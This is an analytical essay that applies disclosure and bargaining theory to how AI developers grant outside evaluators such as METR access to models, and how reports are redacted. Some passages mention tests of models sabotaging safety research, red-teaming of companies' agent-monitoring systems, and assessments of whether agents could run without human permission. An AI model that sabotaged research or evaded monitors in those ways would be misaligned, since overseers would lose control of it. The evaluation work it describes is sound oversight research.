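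An AI developer might be unable to have its model tested because no suitable evaluator had staff available, or because a government had restricted who could see the model. Suppose half the developers at every level are in this position, and the public does not know which half. Among the developers that could take a test, those at levels 1 and 2 refuse. Two-thirds of the untested models then belong to developers that had no choice, and these average 2.5. The other third belong to developers that are hiding their level, and these average 1.5. The public rates the whole group at about 2.17, so refusing benefits a developer at level 2 but not one at level 3.

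This harms developers that have innocent reasons for not being tested. A level 4 developer that cannot arrange a test also gets a rating of 2.17, because the public cannot distinguish it from developers that are hiding something.

If only a tenth of developers were unable to take a test, those at level 2 would volunteer, only those at level 1 would hide, and the public would rate a silent developer at about 1.46. In this example, developers at level 2 start to hide once more than a third of all developers are unable to take the test. Anyone judging a refusal therefore needs some idea of how common such inability is.

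Smith suggests that cost is more likely to explain a firm's silence when the firm clearly has the information, and that Dye's account fits better when outsiders cannot tell whether it does. A frontier developer nearly always has its own test results, so if it doesn't publish them, it either finds publication costly or dislikes the results. A missing external test is harder to interpret, because outsiders usually don't know whether the developer could have arranged one in time.

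### Tests that developers avoid

So far, we have assumed that each developer knows its model's level. In practice, a developer may have to run a test to find out, and it may prefer not to know. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will test and disclose unless the law requires disclosure, a result they call paradoxical.

A disclosure law can discourage testing because it changes how people interpret silence. Without the law, a developer that hasn't run the test looks just like one that is hiding a bad result. If everyone obeys the law, a silent developer must have no result to report, so the public rates its model at the average of 2.5. Suppose a test costs 0.2. Under the law, a developer that doesn't know its model's level can expect 2.3 if it tests (2.5 minus the cost of the test) and 2.5 if it doesn't, so it doesn't test. Without the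 law, if the public treats silence as a sign of level 1, the developer can still expect 2.3 from testing but gets only 1 from staying silent, so it tests.

Polinsky and Shavell found a similar trade-off in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know, but firms learn more about product risks when they can withhold bad results. Polinsky and Shavell note that critics have objected on the same grounds to holding firms liable for nondisclosure, an issue in litigation over drugs, cars and tobacco.

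More testing is not always better, however. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), which used an earlier model, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. A seller may spend money on a test that changes only the price the buyer pays. That worry seems less serious for tests of catastrophic risk, because a result can lead the developer to repair its safeguards.

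AI developers need to know how well their models write code or answer scientific questions, because they sell those abilities. They have less commercial need to know whether a model would sabotage safety research, so a duty to publish results would probably discourage those tests first. This would be hard to detect, because a skipped test produces no results that could leak. Requiring developers to run certain tests as well as publish the results would remove the incentive to avoid testing, at least for those tests.

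### Results that developers leave out

A developer that has run many tests can publish only the most favorable results. Milgrom analyzed a version of the salesman's problem in which the buyer can absorb only some of the available data. The salesman reports the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. This assumption keeps the buyer from being fooled, but he can make it only because he knows how many items there were.

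Readers of a developer's safety report often don't know how many tests the developer ran, and the number can matter a great deal. Suppose a safe model passes any given test 80% of the time and a dangerous one passes 50% of the time, with independent results. A reader who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous then sees two passes. If the developer ran only those two tests, the probability that the model is safe rises to 72%. If it ran five and would have published any two passes, the probability rises only to 55%, because 81% of dangerous models would pass at least two of the five. A developer could remove this doubt by announcing its tests before running them.

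The design of a test can conceal as much as selective publication of its results. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who don't yet know the quality of their product and can choose both the test and whether to reveal the result. They expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate such a market. If there were four equally likely safety levels and the pass mark were level 2, the public could infer only that passing models average level 3, and a developer at level 2 would look as safe as one at level 4. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a social planner could improve the information, and spend less on testing, by raising the standard. This is some reason for caution about safety claims that report only whether a model is above or below a threshold the developer set itself.

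### Whether the audience notices

Unravelling also depends on the public being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender had revealed. The researchers also asked the players what they believed, to distinguish senders who misjudged their audience from receivers who failed to be suspicious.

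Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, contrary to the prediction that nearly everyone would disclose. The amount they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of what they had not been told unless they got repeated feedback.

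Staying silent can benefit a developer even if only some readers make this mistake. Suppose developers care about their average rating across all readers, and 70% of readers rate any untested model at 2.5 while the other 30% reason correctly. If developers at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, the careful readers rate untested models at 1.5, which brings the overall average to 2.2. A level 2 developer would get only a 2 by testing, so it stays silent, even though testing is free and no developer has an innocent reason to refuse.

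The public gets much less feedback about AI models than players can get in a repeated game. A reader who gives an untested model the benefit of the doubt may never find out whether that was a mistake, particularly if the danger is rare or nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. But a developer may care most about the views of a few governments, large customers and specialists, who have more reason to think carefully than players in a laboratory.

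### Participation from 2023 to 2026

In 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch complained that developers were hardly using external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but had apparently received no special access since. The only recent case the blog found in public information was Google DeepMind sharing Gemini models with AISI. The blog considered this access minimal because the evaluators could not fine-tune the models or use a version without safety training.

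The survey counted only tests by teams that specialize in measuring dangerous capabilities. Every notable American developer had promised the White House that outsiders would red-team its models, or try to provoke harmful behavior, but AI Lab Watch did not accept this as a substitute. It estimated that each expert in a typical red-teaming exercise spent about 10 hours on open-ended probing, while an evaluation team used tests that had taken about 10,000 hours to develop. A developer that arranged only red-teaming, the shallower kind of testing, could still truthfully report that outsiders had tested its models.

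The complaint is now out of date for some companies. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes ten tests and reviews carried out with developers between October 2025 and early November 2026. The table compares them with what the 2024 survey found.

| Developer | Outside testing found by the 2024 survey | On METR's list, October 2025 to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 shared with METR in 2023; nothing current | Seven items: a pre-release test, five reviews of risk reports and a test of internal monitoring |
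| OpenAI | GPT-4 shared with METR in 2023; nothing current | Three items: a pre-release test, a review of methods for the gpt-oss models and a test of internal monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Two Gemini models shared with outside groups, apparently including AISI | None |
| Meta | Red-teaming by outside experts | None |

Some of this work went beyond testing a new model. In two of the projects, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside each company, and found new vulnerabilities in both. The list leaves out several of METR's earlier tests, including the one on GPT-5. It also covers only METR, so the blanks for Google and Meta are not evidence that those companies refused anyone.

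The lapse after mid-2023 fits poorly with the unravelling argument. Once Anthropic and OpenAI had given METR access, a later model without such a test should have looked suspicious. But many people working on AI safety believed that METR still had regular access, which is why AI Lab Watch wrote its post. They couldn't infer anything from the missing tests because they didn't know the tests were missing. The blog itself at first missed the external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro and added it later, so in 2024 even a careful observer could overlook a developer that had taken part.

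The later increase fits the theory better, but other causes could explain it. AISI was still new in 2024, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so developers had more capable evaluators to invite. Governments also pressed companies to take part. If public suspicion had been the main cause, companies without recent tests would probably have faced visible pressure to match Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's list shows that its work has continued with the same two companies and has not spread to others.

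### Refusals the public could see

The public can recognize a refusal only if someone reveals that a developer turned down an evaluator's request for access. METR's list covers finished work and omits failed requests. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not confirm that they lack access to a particular model, and a company could withdraw from a METR pilot without the public knowing. These rules protect unreleased products, but they also make a refusal look the same as an unannounced test.

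Two gaps in testing became public in 2026, and neither is good evidence that a developer was hiding a dangerous model. AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, for a reason that did not originate with Anthropic. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the explanation.

The refusals that become public are likely to be more innocent than the rest, so these cases don't show that most refusals are innocent. Developers with a good excuse have a strong reason to publicize it, while those without one would prefer that nobody knew an evaluator had asked.

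The gap that AI Lab Watch described in 2024 is harder to judge. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support, which would count as a cost of disclosure. AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be difficult to provide but could not see why simple API access would be. Part of the difficulty was apparently temporary, because Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems. AI Lab Watch also acknowledged that sharing a model early could leak its abilities or release date. These explanations are plausible, but a company that feared the results could have given the same ones.

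Under its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may report the company's refusals to attest to what employees said. Evaluators could also report refusals of access by publishing each request, the developer's answer and the reason given, after the model's release if necessary. In the example where half of developers cannot take a test, the public could then recognize those with a genuine excuse. A refusal by any other developer would no longer get a rating of 2.17, and if testing were cheap, the rating would fall back toward 1.

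## How access is bargained for and why agreements fail

Many refusals are objections to particular terms. A developer that rejects a month of access to a model's internals might accept two weeks through an API, and the evaluator might accept that too. But when several deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, the two sides can prefer different ones and fail to agree on any.

### Dividing the gains

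Suppose a deep evaluation would produce a total gain of 10 for a developer and an evaluator, and they can shift the gain between them by changing the terms. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting the split, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare with later theories. The rule depends on each side's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without a deal. The parties choose the deal that maximizes

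(*E* − *e*) × (*D* − *d*)

where *E* and *D* are the payoffs of the evaluator and the developer under the deal, and *e* and *d* are their disagreement payoffs.

If neither side has an alternative to a deal, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 5. If the evaluator could get 4 by testing the public release alone, the product is largest when the evaluator gets 7 and the developer gets 3. Each side receives what it would get without a deal, plus half of the 6 that the deal adds.

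The evaluator's position therefore depends on how useful the public release is. *Model access for third parties*, a blog post from mid-2026, warned that the labs' most powerful models were not available to the public at any price. Public models also come with safeguards that can block research. In the comments, a METR employee wrote that always working under the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable would badly hamper METR's measurement of AI research ability. If such limits reduced the value of testing the public release from 4 to 1, the evaluator's share of the deal would fall from 7 to 5.5. The developer would gain bargaining power even if it had added the safeguards only to prevent misuse. (A legal duty to admit evaluators would have the opposite effect, by lowering the developer's payoff from refusing.)

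The 7–3 split depends on the evaluator getting its 4 when something outside either side's control ends the talks, such as a launch that the developer cannot postpone. An outside option is an alternative that the evaluator can have only by walking out, such as spending its staff time on another company's model. If the evaluator would get 5 by staying in the talks, it would not leave for an outside option worth 4, so the split would remain 5–5. An outside option worth 6 would get the evaluator 6, because the developer would have to match it.

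Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this prediction performed well compared with the usual method of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. The prediction is less reliable when one party can choose between two partners. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, shows that when a seller faces two buyers, a wide range of prices and costly delay are both possible.

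### Whom a launch date hurts

Nash's rule leaves out the back-and-forth of negotiation. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, had two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Waiting reduces what the pie is worth to them. Whoever makes an offer needs to give the other player only as much as they would get by refusing and making the next offer. If a round's delay leaves the first proposer with a fraction *a* of a payoff's value and the other player with a fraction *b*, the first proposer's share is

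(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

If both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. If the other player is less patient and keeps only 0.8, the first proposer gets 71%. As offers come faster, the advantage of going first disappears, but patience remains an advantage. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

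Suppose each day of delay reduces the evaluator's gain by 10% and the developer's by 2%. If the two sides exchange offers rapidly, the evaluator gets about one-sixth of the total and the developer gets the rest. These shares would be reversed if the rates were swapped.

A launch date could put either side in the weaker position. If the talks drag on, a developer that has promised customers an external report must postpone the launch or break its promise. One that can launch without the report loses much less, while the evaluator loses testing days it cannot recover. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, so in that case the date evidently constrained the evaluator more than the developer.

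The developer also knows the launch date better than the evaluator does. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models talks in which only the side making the offers learns that the deadline has arrived. In one equilibrium, that side keeps proposing the terms it prefers and considers conceding only in the final period. A concession that late can still save an ordinary sale, but if a developer holds out for shallow access and offers deep access three days before launch, the evaluator has little time to use it. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask for a fixed number of testing days, counted from when the access starts working.

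### Deals that fail although both sides would gain

So far, each side has known what a deal is worth to the other. Now suppose the evaluator gains 10 from deep access and the developer loses either 2 or 8 by granting it, with equal probability. Only the developer knows how much it would lose. The evaluator makes one final offer of concessions, such as extra help with fixing the safeguards, and loses as much from each concession as the developer gains.

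| Evaluator's final offer | Who accepts | Evaluator's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only the low-cost developer | ½ × (10 − 2) = 4 |
| 8 | Both | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The evaluator does better by offering 2, so half the deals fail, although a deal with a high-cost developer would have created a gain of 2. The evaluator would offer 8 only if it thought the developer had less than a 25% chance of being low-cost. Asking the developer about its cost doesn't help, because a developer with a cost of 2 would gain by claiming a cost of 8.

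These failures are avoidable, because everyone would accept standard terms worth 9 to the developer. If the developer made the final offer instead, it would ask for 10, and the evaluator would have no reason to refuse, since the developer knows the evaluator's valuation. The evaluator accepts some failed deals in order to seek better terms from low-cost developers.

### When no procedure can prevent failure

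Under some conditions, no negotiating rules can secure every worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a single potential buyer, each of whom knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. They assumed that both traders are risk-neutral and can pay each other in money. They also assumed that the two valuations are independent and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. They proved that if participation is voluntary and nobody outside subsidizes the trade, no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

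Both sides gain by misstating their valuations, so a procedure has to reward them for honesty to get accurate ones. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Securing every worthwhile deal would then require an outside subsidy averaging 1.67, which equals the average gain from the deals themselves.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example completes a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 2.5. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but the parties lose only 16% of the possible gains because the failed deals are the ones with the smallest gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the ranges and probabilities. Actual negotiations may do worse, because nobody designed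 them to follow the best procedure.

The theorem doesn't cover the example with costs of 2 and 8, because every deal in it was worthwhile and the cost could take only two values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give their own example in which a perfect procedure exists because each side has only two possible valuations. The seller values the item at 1 or 4, the buyer values it at 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a sale exactly when one is worthwhile. If every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, no procedure works perfectly.

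Access to AI models meets some of the theorem's conditions better than others.

| Condition | Fit with access to AI models |
|---|---|
| Each side privately knows its own valuation | Good, although both may be unsure what a test will find |
| The valuations are independent | Poor: if a model is dangerous, a test is more useful and its result more damaging |
| The ranges overlap | Good for access to a model's internals; doubtful for a basic API connection, which may cost the developer little |
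| Participation is voluntary | Good where no law requires access |
| Nobody subsidizes the deal | Partial: donors pay METR's costs but do not compensate developers |
| The parties trade one object for money and are neutral toward risk | Poor: access has many parts and usually no price, and a developer may fear a rare but ruinous leak |

Relaxing these conditions can make agreement easier. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) finds that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their private information does not affect their payoffs too strongly. It also cites a 1991 result by McAfee that efficient trade is possible when the expected gains are large and a third party can cover any shortfall. A donor or government could do this by paying for a secure testing facility on the developer's premises. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset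 Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the setting to two assets, which is still much simpler than a deal covering model versions, documents, staff and time.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that access deals must sometimes fail. It is most relevant to white-box access, where the developer's cost could plausibly exceed the benefit to the evaluator. For basic access, the benefit almost certainly exceeds the cost, so standard terms should work, and talks are more likely to break down because of hard bargaining, neglect or fear of the results.

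### Delay as a signal

The evaluator's offer of 2 worked because it was final. If the evaluator were likely to return with an offer of 8, even a low-cost developer would refuse the first offer and wait. The evaluator could discourage this by offering 5 immediately or 8 after a delay long enough to halve the value of the deal to both sides. A low-cost developer would then have no reason to wait, because it would gain 3 either way (3 now, or half of 6 later). A high-cost developer would wait because it would lose 3 by accepting now, so it would still reach a deal, but the delay would halve the deal's value.

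Delay can thus provide evidence that words alone cannot. Admati and Perry (1987) found equilibria in which bargainers wait to signal their strength, and the delay persists even when they can make offers very quickly. Cramton (1992) applies the idea to both sides of a trade. A seller who places little value on the object expects to gain a lot from selling it and so is less willing to wait.

If the parties also pay to keep negotiating, some will give up. In the model in Cramton's *Dynamic Bargaining*, a buyer ends the talks if its profit from the trade would be smaller than these costs, and the gains from the trade are lost. A small evaluator that needs lawyers and senior staff for months of negotiation could also face costs larger than its gain from a deal, particularly if each developer wants its own contract.

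An evaluator still can't infer much from a slow reply. The developer may have high costs, be acting as if it does, or have nobody assigned to answer. Bargaining theory gives limited help in telling these apart, because many patterns of delay are consistent with rational behavior. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues say the field's most pressing challenge is to develop a sound theory of bargaining under incomplete information. They suspect that doubts about how rational the other side is matter at least as much as doubts about its preferences.

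### Tests built for one developer

An evaluator often has to spend money before it knows the terms of access. Suppose it spends 6 on tests that work only with one developer's interface and safeguards. The tests make possible a deal worth 10 to the two sides together, so building them would create a net gain of 4. But the evaluator cannot recover the 6 if the talks fail, so the developer can ignore that cost when they bargain. An equal split of the 10 gives the evaluator 5, a loss of 1, so it won't build the tests if it foresees this outcome.

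Economists call this problem hold-up. A developer can also face it after building a secure access system for one evaluator, which might then demand more staff time or documents. The parties can avoid it by agreeing on terms before either spends much, or by sharing the initial cost. An evaluator can also build tests that work on several developers' models, although such tests may miss weaknesses specific to one model.

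Security measures, such as METR's rules for confidential information, are less exposed to hold-up because an evaluator can use them with every developer. They can also prevent deals from failing. In the example with costs of 2 and 8, suppose better security reduced the higher cost to 5. The evaluator would then gain 5 from an offer that both kinds of developer accept and 4 from the low offer, so it would choose the first and no deal would fail. Reducing the higher cost to anything below 6 would have the same effect.

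Evaluators may still invest in security when something else is keeping them from getting access. *Model access for third parties* includes a comment from its author about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations early access to its Mythos models. The author had expected security to be the main obstacle for safety groups, but Anthropic chose participants that ran critical software and infrastructure, so a small research group could not have got in by spending more on security.

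### Repeated dealing and public promises

A developer that expects to need an evaluator again has a reason to treat it well. Suppose each evaluation is worth 3 to the developer, and it could gain another 4 by cutting off access halfway through. If the evaluator would then refuse to work with it again, the developer gains 4 once and loses 3 on every later model. Keeping its word is better for the developer if it values each future evaluation at least 57% as much as the one before. This condition is easier to meet when releases are frequent. A developer that expects to stop releasing models, or that can easily replace the evaluator, loses less by cutting off access.

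Dealing repeatedly can also reduce the failures caused by private information, because a party can accept poor terms now in return for better ones later. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) examines when this is enough to secure every worthwhile trade. Very impatient parties still face the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. An intermediary could help by covering a shortfall in one round and recovering it later, but the parties would have to trust it to continue.

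METR and Anthropic now deal with each other often. In March 2026, METR published two pieces of work on the company two weeks apart. This is consistent with both sides valuing the relationship, although Anthropic may have wanted each piece of work for its own sake.

Both sides may also hold back to protect their relationship. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, the METR employee said that METR is not very adversarial with labs from day to day and has ways to pressure them that it doesn't use. The employee, who develops test methods and does not run evaluations, guessed that if a lab denied METR access it needed, METR would eventually say so, usually in its report on the model. It would also tell the government if the missing access meant that it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. A written policy would make the threat of disclosure more credible to developers.

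A developer can bind itself to provide access by making a public promise. If breaking the promise meant a loss of trust worth 8 to the developer, both kinds of developer in the earlier example would provide access without any concession from the evaluator. The promise has to be specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach, and the lapse in METR's access after mid-2023 shows how easily they can miss one.

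In 2024, a commenter on AI Lab Watch's complaint about missing evaluations proposed that once at least ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR must have access too. Labs would adopt the rule through public agreements and enforce it themselves. In a legal version, a government-approved auditor would take METR's place. The commenter also suggested a small login tool that would show METR any changes in who had access, with codenames for the models or people if necessary.

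The rule would remove several of the problems described above. Headcount is easier to check than danger, and the developer would not have to decide whether a model was risky enough to need outside scrutiny. METR would probably get access well before a launch, since developers use their models internally first. The parties would also not have to negotiate a start date. A developer could evade the rule by limiting a frontier model to nine people, but this would make the model much less useful to the developer.

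But the proposal covers only the first step. One METR employee with a chat window could not carry out a deep evaluation, and the rule doesn't specify computing power, documents, model versions without safeguards, or the right to publish. Counting people also works less well when AI agents do much of a lab's research, because nine employees could direct thousands of agents. A better version might also count use by agents and specify a minimum depth of access. In autumn 2026, Anthropic decided to give a METR team access close to that of employees. This went further than the rule would require, but it was negotiated with one developer and did not bind the others.

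### Public benefits and unpriced terms

In most bargaining models, each party seeks its own benefit. METR and AISI mainly want to reduce risks to the public, which can weaken their position. An evaluator that believes an untested model could cause a disaster loses a lot if the talks fail, so it may accept poor terms. But a shallow test could do harm by falsely reassuring people. An evaluator that takes this seriously may prefer no deal to a bad one, so it can demand better terms. Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 may have helped it in later negotiations by showing that its participation did not guarantee a verdict.

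The public would benefit from a safety evaluation but takes no part in negotiating access. If deep access were worth 4 to the evaluator and 20 to the public but cost the developer 6, an evaluator and developer acting for themselves would make no deal, because no price would leave them both better off. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) studies a closer case, in which everyone in a group shares the outcome and the payment. Having many members on each side seems to offer a way around the impossibility theorem. But those members take part in the trade, while most people who would benefit from a safety evaluation neither help pay for it nor report what it is worth to them.

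The lack of a price causes a more practical problem. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bargain with its provider over an access fee, which moves value from one side to the other without changing the product. When an evaluator instead accepts less testing time or fewer documents, the evaluation gets worse. Suppose the evaluator loses 2 units of value for each unit the developer gains. Compensating a low-cost developer then takes 4 of the evaluator's 10 units, which still leaves a worthwhile deal. Compensating a high-cost developer would take 16, so that deal fails even if both sides know everything about each other.

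Evaluators could avoid this loss by offering things that help the developer without weakening the test, such as early warning of flaws, advice on repairs or better security. Money would be more flexible, but paying for access would favor well-funded evaluators, and payments from developers to evaluators would give readers more reason to doubt the results.

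## Agreements on confidentiality, redaction, publication and withdrawal

After a developer agrees to give an evaluator access, the two still have to settle what the evaluator may publish, what the developer may redact and whether either can withdraw. METR disclosed how it settled these questions for a pilot exercise it began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The terms of METR's 2026 pilot

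METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The pilot covered whole companies, unlike most earlier evaluations, which covered one model shortly before its release.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, the pace of progress, and how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. No company had the right to block the report. METR called the draft a courtesy and did not ask for approval, but it made minor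 corrections and additions in response to comments.

Companies in METR's pilot could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. It did not note the removal of some details that supported its main claims. A company could also leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not announce the departure.

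METR wrote the private reports before asking for approval, so a company could apparently read the findings about itself before deciding whether to stay. This makes joining much safer. Suppose a company would gain 1 from a good report and lose 10 from a bad one, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a bad one. If it could not withdraw, it would expect to lose 1.2, so it would not join. If it can withdraw silently, it expects to gain 0.8. The public then gets a report it would otherwise have missed, but only if the report is good.

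METR could instead have named the participants at the start, so that a company that left would face some suspicion. The company in the example would still join if the harm to it from that suspicion were less than 4, and readers would learn something if it left. Because METR didn't do this, readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out. But they do know which four finished. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and readers could notice if one of the four was missing from it.

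Another drawback of anonymized findings is that readers who learn that one unnamed company out of four has a problem will suspect all four a little. The other three might like METR to clear them, but METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A company could still say that it was not the one with the problem, but readers would have to take its word for it.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies and that this shaped the pilot. It gave two examples, the silent exit and its relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions. It called the pilot an excellent step toward a method that others could repeat, and said that future assessments need clearer standards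 for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

An evaluator with no relationships to protect might also drop a weak claim of little relevance. But if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company, the report would lean toward the companies even if every sentence in it was true.

### Agreements that required approval

Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports to the company for review and approval. OpenAI reviewed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 in this way. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed some of the material that was removed, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a document that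 METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

A company's right to approve a report can influence the report even if the company never uses that right, because the evaluator may leave out material it expects the company to object to. These omissions don't appear in a list of redactions, which covers only what the company removed from the draft.

Company approval continued after the pilot. In June 2026, OpenAI still had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if they depended on non-public information.

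METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under a different arrangement, in which Anthropic writes the main document and METR comments on both the argument and the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. METR concluded that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers could judge the stated reasons, but only someone with the full text could confirm that they applied to the passages Anthropic had removed.

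METR has also published an unfavorable verdict under this arrangement. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported the company's position on the risks from automated research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and question framing.

In that case, METR had no specific redactions to judge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey, which Anthropic had only summarized. METR did not review whether omitting this evidence was appropriate. A developer can therefore withhold evidence without redacting anything, and a statement about redactions will not cover that evidence.

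### How redaction can bias a report

Suppose an evaluator's draft contains ten findings, four of them alarming, and the developer removes three. If the developer's reasons are unrelated to how alarming a finding is, 40% of the remaining findings will be alarming on average. If it removes three of the alarming ones, only one of the remaining seven, or 14%, will be alarming.

Some agreements forbid a developer from removing a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But redacting trade secrets in good faith can still bias a report, because the evidence that matters most for judging risk may be commercially valuable. Suppose a report has four alarming findings, all of which rely on trade secrets, and six reassuring findings, only one of which does. Removing every trade secret would leave five reassuring findings and no alarming ones.

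An evaluator can limit this bias by stating whether the redactions were material, meaning important to its conclusions. In a hypothetical set of 100 reports, ten originally contained a finding that would have changed a reader's mind. Developers remove those ten findings, along with harmless secrets from 27 other reports. For a reader who knows only that a report has redactions, the chance that something important is missing is 27% (10 in 37). If evaluators flag every material redaction, the chance for a redacted report without a flag falls to zero. If they fail to flag two of the ten, it is about 7% (2 in 29).

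How often evaluators fail to flag an important redaction depends partly on their threshold for mentioning one. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies in its pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But several minor redactions could together change a reader's view, even if none was important enough to mention by itself.

Flagging material redactions also gives developers less reason to hide bad results. Readers who know that something important is missing can be suspicious of the gap, just as they should be of silence under the unravelling argument. A developer will therefore want to make a material redaction only if keeping the secret benefits it more than the suspicion harms it. A flag alone does not show whether the missing evidence was alarming or reassuring, but an evaluator that is free to publish its conclusion can remove much of that doubt.

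### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had both of these rights when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's account of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, figures for computing power and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It conducted about 15 interviews, and two of Anthropic's leading specialists on the subject met frequently with its team.

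The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew the unreleased models by codenames that it understood to differ from Anthropic's internal ones.

METR was highly uncertain about its estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated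 those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information was redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, which limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports.

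According to METR's redaction statement, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secrets they protected. METR therefore included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it into an overall picture.

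Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential information could help other AI developers advance. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

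The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, because evidence about what speeds up research also shows others how to speed it up. The argument also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the missing text. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, so it did not use redaction to make the report reassuring, but it removed much of the support for that conclusion. The missing support matters less to readers who already trust METR than to those who wanted to check its reasoning. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

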